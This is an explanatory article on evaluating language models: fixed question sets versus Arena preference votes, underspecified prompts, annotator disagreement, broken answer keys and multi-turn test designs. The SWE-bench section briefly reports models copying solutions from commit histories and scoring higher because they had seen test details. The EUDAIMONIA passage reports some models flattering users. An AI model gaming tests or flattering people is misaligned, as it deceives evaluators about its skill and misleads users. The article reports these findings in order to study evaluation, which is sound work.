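# Human preference data and fixed question sets: why conversational prompts with loose objectives are harder to score

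## How does collecting conversations differ from collecting questions?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that reply to text with text. Developers, customers and researchers compare them with two kinds of test. The first is a fixed question set, a list of prompts (inputs to the model) written in advance. Each prompt has an answer key, which is either a stored correct answer or an automatic check for marking the reply. The second uses human preference data, which come from conversations. A user writes a message for their own purpose, two models reply, and the user votes for the better reply or calls a tie.

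The makers of a question set write down what counts as a good reply, whereas a user who votes on replies judges them by a standard in their head. Users often leave part of that standard out of the prompt, such as the budget for a trip, the reader of a letter, or the reason for asking. That unwritten part is the implicit objective. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out information needed to decide which reply is best.

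### One record of each kind

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, a study of underspecified prompts, give examples from both ends of the range. "What is the capital of France?" has one short answer. "Give me a sample 5-day itinerary for a Switzerland holiday, starting from Basel" has any number of good ones. Stored as test data, the two look like this:

| | Item in a fixed question set | Preference record |
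|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "What is the capital of France?" | The request for a Swiss itinerary, plus any earlier turns of the conversation |
| Standard | Answer key: "Paris" | None on file |
| Replies | One, from the model under test | Two, from two different models |
| Result | Right or wrong, by a marking rule | Reply A, reply B, a tie, or both bad |
| About the judge | Nothing needed | A session number, sometimes an anonymous user number |

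The marking rule matters as much as the answer key. A rule that accepts any reply containing "Paris" would pass "Not Paris but Lyon", and a rule that accepts only that word would fail "It is Paris." Either rule may be poor, but it gives a reply the same mark no matter who applies it.

A key can also be a program. In SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, each item comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code. According to OpenAI's introduction to a revised version of the set, the key consists of two groups of tests. Tests that fail before the human programmer's fix and pass after it check whether the model solved the problem. Tests that pass both before and after the fix check whether the model broke something that used to work.

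The best-known source of preference records is Arena, a public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 conversations, with one row for each vote. Each row contains the current conversation with each of the two models, everything that came earlier in the session, the result, counts of length and formatting, and tags such as "math" or "creative writing" that a language model assigned afterwards. No listed field records what the user wanted. The release includes almost nothing about the voter, though the session number links votes that probably came from one person. An older Arena release, with 33,000 conversations from 2023, included an anonymised user ID.

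*Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), a paper on training models, prints two replies to the Basel prompt that can serve as a sample record. One reply plans a train tour that starts in the old town of Basel, goes to Interlaken, Lucerne, Zermatt and Bern, and returns to Basel. The other plans a car tour and gives a distance and driving time for each day, but its fourth day repeats the first and its fifth repeats the second. The prompt asks for five days in Switzerland, starting from Basel. An automatic check could test all three conditions, and both replies would pass. But nearly any traveller would count the repeated days against the car tour, so a majority would probably prefer the train tour.

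A stronger competing response makes the vote harder to predict. *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations* (2024) contains another rail tour from Basel, with a boat trip at Lucerne on the second day and the Jungfraujoch and a mountain hike on the third. A fact-checker could mark it down for wrongly calling the Jungfraujoch the highest point in Switzerland, but whether that error matters more than the boat trip depends on the traveller. Malaviya and colleagues suggest follow-up questions for this prompt about the budget, preferred activities and company, none of which it specifies. They offer three budgets, four types of activity and four kinds of company. These options alone describe 48 different travellers who could have typed the same prompt.

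### What the organisers settle in advance

The people who write a fixed question set choose the prompts, answer key, marking rule and weight of each item before any model answers. Arena's organisers decide how to pair the models and which buttons to show, but visitors to the site write the prompts and vote by their own standards.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the site, that they ask users to compare answers rather than grade them because a large crowd could hardly apply one grading scheme consistently. The current instruction to voters, in Arena's *How It Works*, is to decide which answer "best fits your needs", which leaves each voter to decide what counts as good.

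Marking replies by their similarity to a model itinerary does not solve this problem, because a handful of stored answers cannot cover all the acceptable replies to an open request. Zhang, Mai and colleagues give an example in *HELM Instruct*, a testing framework from Stanford. If the prompt asks for a weekend activity and the stored answer suggests sport, a reply that recommends dinner with friends is acceptable but gets a very low score because it shares few words with the stored answer.

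Zhang and colleagues also criticize bare votes. In one of their examples, a user asks how to get the smell out of gym shoes. One reply is two sentences and the other is a long list of steps. A reader may prefer the short one for its brevity or the long one for its detail, but the vote does not record the reason. Votes are also only relative, so a model that wins most of its comparisons may invent facts in 1% of its replies or in 50%, and no one could tell which from the votes alone. Arena's "both are bad" button recovers a little of this missing information.

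### Static or live, key or preference

Chiang and colleagues sort tests along two lines. The prompts are either static, the same list on every run, or live, with fresh ones arriving all the time. The score rests either on an answer key (they call it ground truth) or on human preference, or an approximation of human preference by a language model. This gives four combinations, and all four exist:

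| | Answer key | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Static prompts | FrontierMath: several hundred mathematics problems | Arena-Hard's creative-writing part: a frozen list of Arena users' prompts, with a language model as judge |
| Live prompts | Codeforces: new problems at each programming contest | Arena: whatever users type |

Whether prompts are fixed or newly collected is separate from whether responses are scored against an answer key or by human preference. People tend to confuse the two because they compare fixed questions that have answer keys with live conversations judged by preference. A new Codeforces problem is as fresh as anything on Arena, yet it is easy to score because its author supplies tests. A list of creative-writing prompts has no answer key, even if the list never changes. The difficulty therefore comes from scoring by preference, and fixing the prompts doesn't remove it.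 Fixing them may even make scoring harder, because a judge working through the list has to guess what someone else wanted, whereas Arena voters judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves.

Static prompts have their own problems, contamination and saturation. Contamination happens when the questions, and often the answers, end up in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. SWE-bench is exposed to this because its items come from public projects whose fixes are on the web. Most FrontierMath problems are kept unpublished for the same reason. Saturation happens when the best models get nearly everything right, so the set no longer separates them. On a set of 500 questions, the difference between 98% and 99% is only five questions. GLUE, an early collection of language tasks, became saturated and needed a harder successor.

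Pairwise votes have no such ceiling, since a clear majority of voters can still prefer one of two excellent models. Live prompts also reduce contamination, because a model cannot have trained on messages people wrote after its training ended. Chiang and colleagues add that static questions with answer keys miss the open-ended, back-and-forth way people use these systems, and that for many complex tasks a definite correct answer is hard or impossible to establish.

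### How Arena gathers its votes

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, on anything they like. Two anonymous models reply side by side, and visitors can vote immediately or keep talking to the same pair until they prefer one. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the site reveals the models' names after the vote and draws a new pair for the next reply if the visitor continues. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

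The new pair of models continues the same conversation. Both models receive the winning reply from the previous round as context. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each model instead receives the previous reply from its own side of the screen. In the 2025 data, about 70% of votes were the first in their session. In the remaining 30% or so, the models were continuing a conversation that other models had partly written. The longest session had 118 votes.

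Arena has since added a second stream of votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an experiment, running since March 2026, that turns 10% of direct chats (ordinary conversations with a single model) into battles between two random models. These votes have also counted since 12 May. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more programming, and every vote is a choice of A or B because Arena leaves out battles in which the user skips the vote. In the new data, voters favoured the reply on the left, and a model had an advantage if the earlier turns came from a model of the same company. Arena estimates both biases and corrects for them in the Bradley-Terry model, the formula that gives each model one score and predicts votes from the differences between scores.

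Arena also discards votes where a reply reveals which model wrote it, and votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. The old version of its video rankings, on the chat service Discord, let bystanders vote on other people's prompts, but since March 2026 only the prompt's author may vote.

The site has grown quickly. In January 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models. On 22 November 2026, the text ranking alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Each vote compares two models, so the average is roughly 43,000 comparisons per model, though popular and recent models will be far from it.

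### Sampling noise and the quantity behind it

With millions of votes, chance matters little for most comparisons. Even in small samples, votes are only slightly noisier than questions. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of cases. A model that answers 80% of 500 questions correctly has a margin of about ±3.5 percentage points, while one that wins 55% of 500 votes has a margin of about ±4.4. The second margin is larger only because p(1 − p) is largest when p is near one half, and about 770 votes would reduce it to ±3.5.

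This calculation makes the votes look slightly more precise than they are, because the formula assumes independent cases and several votes from one session are not independent. Fixed sets also let an analyst compare two models question by question, whereas prompts on Arena almost never recur across pairs of models, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes about the 2025 release. Both problems widen the true margin of error, and more votes are needed to narrow it.

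More votes do not change what the percentage is a percentage of. On the fixed set it is the share of these questions that the model gets right by this key. The corresponding quantity for votes is an average over people as well as prompts:

W(A, B) = the average, over users u and their prompts x, of the probability that u prefers A's reply to B's on x.

Suppose 500 people send the Basel prompt, and model A, which plans by rail, beats model B, which plans by road, with 55% of the votes. Each person might lean slightly towards A and choose it 55 times in 100. Or 275 of them might want to travel by train and always choose A, while the other 225 have a car and always choose B. A million votes would shrink the margin of error to about ±0.1 percentage points, but the result would still fit both explanations equally well. If the second is true, "A is better" is wrong for 45% of the people who asked.

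An evaluator would have to put the same choice to the same people more than once, or know who has a car, to tell the two explanations apart. Arena's records include neither repeated votes of this kind nor information about who has a car. They usually contain one vote, by one person, on a prompt that no one else will send in quite the same form. If more drivers visit next year, model A's win rate will fall although neither model has changed. When Arena began to count votes from direct chats, it said the distribution of prompts would change and scores might shift slightly.

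A score on a fixed set is an average too, so a model can score 80% overall while failing every geometry question. But the set's owners have the full list of questions, so they can see what the missed ones have in common and compute a separate geometry score if a user cares about that.

### When the answer key is wrong

All this assumes that the answer key is correct, but in 2026 several prominent keys turned out to contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a set run by the research institute Epoch AI, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), addressed errors in 42% of them. According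 to a breakdown on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which matches the 42% figure and leaves 338 problems. The margin of error doesn't reflect such errors, because a wrong key produces the same wrong mark on every run.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of the coding test SWE-bench that it had helped to produce. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models that had seen the tasks in training did better, because they knew details that were needed to pass the tests but missing from the task descriptions. Scores could therefore rise because models had seen more of the test, without any gain in skill.

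OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. By July it had audited that set too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If every broken task rejected good work, a perfect programmer would score about 70%. OpenAI has a stake in the audit because its own models compete on these tests. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public logs of past changes.

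Many of the coding faults are underspecified prompts inside a fixed set. A test may require a particular name for a piece of code, chosen by the programmer who wrote the original fix, that the task description never mentions. But the unstated requirement is recorded, so a reviewer can compare the task, the test and the original fix, find the mismatch, and then add the name to the description, loosen the test or delete the item. If only the key changes, anyone who kept the models' replies can mark them again. A wrong answer in a mathematics key can also be corrected, because a proof settles the dispute whatever the key's author believed.

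A reviewer cannot check a vote this way. Suppose a voter chose the car tour of Switzerland even though it repeated days. They may have chosen it by mistake because they stopped reading after the third day, or they may have preferred it because they had a car and only that reply gave driving times. The record is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who "corrected" the vote would only replace the voter's preference with their own. Chiang and colleagues found that votes agree well with expert judgements. This shows that many people want similar things from a reply, but a reviewer cannot use it to determine what this voter wanted.

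Arena can remove records, as it did in February 2026 when it began filtering "noisy or underspecified prompts" out of its text-to-image ranking to make the results more reliable. The remaining votes are probably easier to interpret, but they no longer cover people who ask for a picture in a few loose words, as people commonly do.

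## Why do many conversational prompts have no single best answer?

The request for a Swiss itinerary is hard to score because it leaves out the traveller's budget, companions and tastes. Other prompts are hard to score because they are ambiguous or subjective. "What is a transformer?" has a correct answer once it is clear whether the user means the electrical device or the kind of neural network. "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" would still be a matter of opinion even if the user added background.

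### Types of prompt and how common they are

Malaviya and colleagues developed a list of five types by reading prompts, and then had OpenAI's model GPT-4o label 3,580 prompts from five evaluation datasets:

| Type | Example | What is left open | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | Which league, and in which sport | 18% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | Which meaning of the word | 2% |
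| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | What counts as great | 19% |
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | What to include, and at what length and level | 76% |
| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | Almost nothing | 27% |

A user can fix an incomplete prompt by adding the missing fact, and an ambiguous one by saying which meaning they intend. Adding facts does not settle a subjective question, though knowing the user's values may narrow the range of good answers. An open-ended prompt may be clear and still allow many good replies.

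The shares add up to 142% because one prompt can have several labels. The question about the best team, for example, is both incomplete and subjective. The share of prompts that are incomplete, ambiguous or subjective could therefore be from 19%, if the three labels overlap as much as possible, to 39%, if they never overlap. At least 3.6% of the prompts must be labelled both open-ended and closed-ended, which look like opposites. Some of these may ask for both a fact and an explanation, and others are probably labelling mistakes.

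GPT-4o also had only the text of each prompt, so it could label a prompt ambiguous when the meaning was clear to the person who wrote it, such as an electrician asking what a transformer is. But the 2% figure for ambiguous prompts may be too low, because a model that reads a word in its most common sense can miss the other senses. The figures mostly describe one site, Arena, which supplied 2,500 of the 3,580 prompts.

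Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found a similar share in a different source, the WildChat collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Of the short English prompts they took from it, 26,070 were classified as open-ended (allowing several valid answers) and 8,817 as closed-ended (allowing one), so about 75% were open-ended. GPT-4o did the sorting here too, so the match doesn't show that its labels are right.

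An open-ended prompt can still have a reply that nearly everyone prefers. Malaviya and colleagues also used three language models to classify whether each prompt needed more context to be answered well. All three classified 1,881 prompts, or 53%, as needing it, well below the 76% that GPT-4o labelled open-ended. To find out how often people's preferences split, researchers need several people to judge the same two replies.

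### How often people disagree about the same pair

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets of this kind, built mainly from real users' requests. Third-party annotators, who did not write the prompts, judged the replies. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of replies, four annotators per pair either call a tie or choose a reply and say whether it is slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators score each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

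A pair of replies counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Such percentages depend on how many people judge each pair, because every extra judge is another chance of dissent. They also ignore agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for luck:

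κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree half the time. If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs, and each chooses A half the time, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The penalty is the square of the distance between two answers. On a five-step scale from "A much better" to "B much better", the penalty is 1 for neighbouring answers and 16 for opposite ends. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the actual penalty to the penalty expected by chance. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the actual penalties were 73% and 61% of those expected by chance.

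Both values are low. According to *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), a common threshold for strong agreement is 0.60. People can reach that threshold when they have a written rule to apply. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators who checked whether a reply broke a stated rule agreed in 88.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.76.

However, kappa can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. If two annotators each choose the longer reply 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17.

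Other datasets from 2025 and 2026 show very different agreement rates. In *TaP* (2025), annotators could choose A, B or a tie, and agreement approached 80% on 300 pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two annotators agreed only 56% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of annotators, was 0.118. These annotators had passed two attention checks, so inattention is an unlikely explanation for the low agreement.

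Agreement rates vary partly because of how researchers count ties. Two people who compared research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave the same answer in 44% of cases and chose opposite sides in only 10%. In the other 46%, one called a tie and the other didn't. Agreement also depends on the number of judges. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five annotators label each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about 25% of items. That is the rate we would expect if each annotator independently gave the usual label 76% of the time, so it is not necessarily much worse than 56% agreement between two people. None of these figures replaces the 39% and 24%, because the tasks, scales and numbers of judges differ.

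### What the disagreements are about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity (length and detail) | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
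| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity (technical level) | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both replies refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is an example of an underspecified task. PostgreSQL is a database program, and a server running it waits for commands and returns data. One model described itself as a robust and scalable server. The other replied with "postgres=#", which the program shows when it is ready for a command, and a question about what to do next. The second reply suits someone who wants to practise database commands, while the first suits someone who wants a short character sketch, perhaps for a lesson. Both replies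 follow the prompt, so an annotator has to decide what the user meant before choosing between them.

The person who wrote the prompt presumably knew what they meant, so there may well have been a best reply for them, even though no reply is best for everyone who might type the same words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most disagreements to "individual predilections", but two annotators with identical tastes could also disagree about this pair if they guessed differently about the prompt writer's purpose.

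A prompt can also leave the right length for an answer unclear. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One model answered in 356 words, with a numbered list of factors to consider, and the other answered in 53. An annotator who votes for the short answer may be expressing their own taste or imagining a user who is standing in a shop and wants a quick answer.

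Choosing between some pairs of replies is closer to a matter of pure taste. One prompt asks for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and both models matched the style. In cases like this, the person who wrote the prompt might not have known what they wanted until they read the replies.

How often each cause occurs also depends on the prompts in the dataset. Disagreements over safety and kinds of refusal are common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 figures. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic safety dataset, and its annotators saw questions such as which physical punishments are acceptable for a pet.

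Style may matter most to annotators partly because the models' replies have similar content. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to 100 open-ended prompts and found that different models often expressed the same ideas, sometimes in the same phrases. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river. If two replies have nearly the same content, annotators can choose between them only by length, format and wording.

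Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested what happens when the replies do differ in content. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, people chose among an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama model and three replies that the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Two took opposite positions, such as traditional and secular, and the third was balanced.

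In every country, most people's choices averaged out near the middle, but substantial groups leaned each way, so an evaluator could not predict which reply someone prefers from nationality alone. People rarely get this choice from ordinary model output. In 60–80% of the sets of four replies the researchers drew from a model, none reflected traditional values, or none put physical and economic security first. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and wants a reply that draws on their faith may never get to vote for one.

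The disagreement rates in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 may therefore understate how much people's preferences differ. The survey does not provide a better estimate, because its researchers chose replies that would bring out differences in values. They have since released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, in which at least ten people judged the replies to each of more than 2,500 prompts.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

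Many methods for learning from votes assume that one reply in each pair is better and that annotators sometimes choose the other by random error. If so, these errors would cancel out as votes accumulate, and the majority would usually be right. The share of pairs on which annotators disagree doesn't disprove this assumption. If every annotator independently picked the better reply 90% of the time, four annotators would still disagree on 34% of pairs.

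The low kappa is harder to explain by random mistakes. If annotators chose the worse reply in 10% of plain choices between A and B, kappa would be 0.64. For kappa to fall to about 0.27, the level in MultiPref, they would have to choose the worse reply in roughly 24% of pairs. This calculation is rough because it ignores ties and degrees of preference, but people who read both replies would have to be remarkably careless to make that many random mistakes.

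Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that most disagreements reflect different points of view. They base this mainly on their conclusion that factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of the disagreements. Their argument is convincing for the PostgreSQL pair, because a careful annotator could defend either vote.

The breakdown of causes is weaker as a general estimate, because the researchers assigned the causes by hand, after the fact, and only for pairs where preferences diverged. Two replies nearly always differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason will often find one there, and pairs on which everyone agreed may differ just as much. When three of the researchers labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement. The samples are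 also small, so a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points with 100 pairs and 11 with 50.

Some diverging pairs do have a better reply. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a certain group in number theory, and a model recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. An annotator who knows the subject would reject this reply, but others might like its confident explanation. Errors are among the causes of disagreement in 14% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, and an expert could settle many of these disputes.

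A more direct test is to ask the same people again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of them. Where they had first called one reply slightly better, they chose it again in only 17 of 29 cases. For a plain choice between two replies, 68% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36, close to the agreement between different people in HelpSteer2. The sample is tiny and the task was different, but the result weakens the case for treating low kappa between people as evidence of lasting differences in taste, since people may disagree with their own earlier choices just as much.

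Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found similar instability in PRISM, a dataset in which people score replies out of 100. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's judgements.) They examined 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair scored by one person. In 136 pairs, or 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

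Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these inconsistent cases, in which the text was identical both times. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without having an opinion. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot. One person gave 87 points, and later 54, to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Non-attitudes therefore made up 57% of the inconsistent cases examined, not of all votes. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better.

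Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so carelessness does not explain all of them. They also describe disagreement that arises because annotators interpret the criterion differently. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question would not reveal this difference, because each annotator would give the same vote every time.

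In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which compares how people and language models classify texts, the models disagreed with people, and with one another, mostly on the texts that had already divided people. Purely random mistakes should be spread evenly over the texts, so this pattern suggests that the disagreement comes partly from the texts themselves, although a difficult text can produce more mistakes without having two defensible answers. The evidence for underspecified prompts is more direct. Malaviya and colleagues found that evaluators agreed somewhat more often when they were told more about the user.

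On this evidence random error cannot account for all the disagreement, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues probably overestimate the share that reflects settled preferences.

### What a majority label discards

Developers often reduce the votes on a pair to the majority's choice, so votes of 4–0 and 3–1 produce the same record. If three annotators preferred the simulated PostgreSQL server and one preferred the self-description, the record would list the simulated server as the better reply, with no sign that the prompt had a second reading. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual votes from the makers of both datasets and published them.

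This loss matters because developers use such data to train reward models, which predict how much people will like a reply, and then train chatbots to produce replies that those models score highly. If people are split between two replies, a good reward model should predict a small difference between them or otherwise signal that opinions differ. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted about as clear a winner on divisive pairs as on agreed ones. One of their models, trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 where they were sharply divided, and 0.86 where most had called a tie.

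They also tested whether a small predicted gap could identify the sharply divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair. Reward models built on the Bradley-Terry model scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training them on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not help. A single score per reply, like a win rate, cannot distinguish a pair that most people are indifferent about from one that splits them evenly.

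Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained reward models that predict two numbers for each reply, an average score and a spread for how much people differ about it. When two replies have equal averages, a small spread should produce many ties and a large spread should produce strong votes on both sides. These models predicted individual votes about as accurately as standard ones and were better at finding divided pairs, with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Even this model would rank a divided pair above one that isn't divided only about 65 times in 100, so developers still need several votes on a pair to know whether people are split over it.

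## Can a recorded conversation be reused to test a new model?

Researchers can show the same pair of replies to any number of annotators and ask every new model the same question. Longer conversations are harder to reuse because each user message after the first responds to something a particular model wrote.

Suppose a couple with a small child send the request for a five-day Swiss itinerary from Basel. Model A plans a rail tour with a night in Zermatt. The couple reply that Zermatt is too expensive and ask for an alternative, and model A suggests a second day in Lucerne. In their third message, they ask whether the trains have room for a pushchair. The couple didn't mention their budget or their child in the first message. They brought them up later because model A's plan made them relevant.

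An evaluator now sends the same three messages to model B. B answers the first with a car tour that goes nowhere near Zermatt, so the couple's second message is a complaint about a stop B didn't propose, and their third is a question about trains B didn't suggest. The couple would have written something else to B. If every reply could lead to any of five follow-ups, there would be 25 possible sequences by the third message, and a recording contains only one. As Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, real dialogues are hard to reproduce in a fixed collection, so developers typically test dialogue systems with simulated or real users.

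### Four ways to continue the conversation

| Design | User's later messages | Earlier replies that the model sees | User's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted follow-ups | Fixed in advance | Its own | Whatever the script states |
| Fixed history | Fixed by the recording | Someone else's | Visible only through the recorded messages |
| Simulated user | New each time | Its own | Fixed by a written brief |
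| Live user | New each time | Usually its own | The user's, and free to change |

The writer of a scripted test prepares all the user's messages before any model replies. MT-Bench, a popular test from 2023, has 80 such conversations with two user messages each. For the Swiss trip, the second message might be "Now halve the cost" and the third "Now adapt it for a family with a pushchair". Both make sense after almost any itinerary. But asking to halve the cost is unfair to a model whose first plan was already cheap, and a model that asks who is travelling gets no answer until the third message.

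In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) call a conversation episodic when each message sets a subtask that an evaluator can mark on its own. They argue that episodic tests overestimate models' performance because models rarely have to combine details from several messages in them to work out what the user wants.

With a fixed history, model B reads the couple's first message, model A's rail tour and the complaint about Zermatt, and writes only the next reply. The evaluator can run a separate test with the conversation up to the pushchair question. Every model responds to identical text, and the complaint makes sense because it follows the plan it refers to. But B has to repair A's plan, and gets no credit for the cheaper one it might have made at the start.

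*EUDAIMONIA*, which checks replies against written rules on matters such as flattery, uses this design with real conversations. For the 15 models tested both ways, the rankings on whole conversations and on opening messages had a correlation of 0.73. However, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 fell from fifth and sixth place on opening messages to 11th and 14th on whole conversations, mainly because they flattered users and imitated human speech far more often. Testing only first replies would have missed this change. The recorded history may also contribute to it, since a model that reads several flattering replies in the assistant's role could continue in the same tone.

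Scores on recorded follow-ups are also hard to interpret because a drop can have several causes. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 after the first question, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. The models may have lost track of the conversation, or the second questions may have been harder. The second questions may also have fitted the models' first answers badly, because the patients wrote them without having read those answers.

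To simulate a user, the evaluator writes a brief, such as a family of three with a pushchair, no car and 2,000 francs to spend, and a language model plays the part. The simulator can answer if model B asks about the budget, and object if B proposes a car tour. The user's messages now follow from B's replies, and the evaluator can use the same brief for every model, but has to decide in advance what the family wants.

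Live users, such as Arena's visitors, bring their own objectives and may change them during the conversation. For example, a couple planning a trip with model A may read about Zermatt, decide that it is worth the money, and save on something else. The evaluator can't repeat this with model B, because the couple have already seen A's plan and another couple would want a different trip, so each new model needs new conversations.

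### Comparing a model's next line with a writer's

UPHELD, the dataset behind *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, shows how much an evaluator can do with a fixed history. Ilija Subasic and two colleagues at Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, hired professional writers to script dialogues between someone who wants help and someone who gives it. The topics include travel planning, choosing a phone and mathematics homework. The writers decided how each conversation developed and when it ended. The conversations averaged 11.29 turns, counting both speakers.

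At every turn, the researchers hid the writer's next line and had language models write one instead. Annotators then saw the conversation so far, the writer's line and a model's line, without being told where either came from. They rated three things:

- **Content:** whether the two lines give the same information, from 1 to 5.
- **Style:** whether they sound like the same person, on three levels.
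- **Reasonableness:** whether the model's line is a reasonable way to continue, yes or no.

Five annotators rated each of 30,715 continuations, which should give 153,575 labels. Subasic and colleagues report 153,578, only three more. They also give a figure of just over 36,000 annotations in the abstract and 36,873 in a table comparing datasets, but neither figure is consistent with five ratings per continuation.

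The researchers chose the yes-or-no scale after a pilot study in which they asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to rank reasonable replies consistently, and tended to think that a reply either made sense or didn't. Pairwise votes have the same problem, since a voter who finds both replies reasonable has to call a tie or choose for some other reason.

Yes-or-no ratings allow for many good replies, but they barely separate the models. Every model except a control that inserted random lines scored well above 80% for reasonableness. The content and style ratings separate models better, but they measure how close a reply is to the line one writer wrote. Under the instructions, a wordier reply gets a content score of at most 3, even if it includes everything the writer wrote and suits the conversation.

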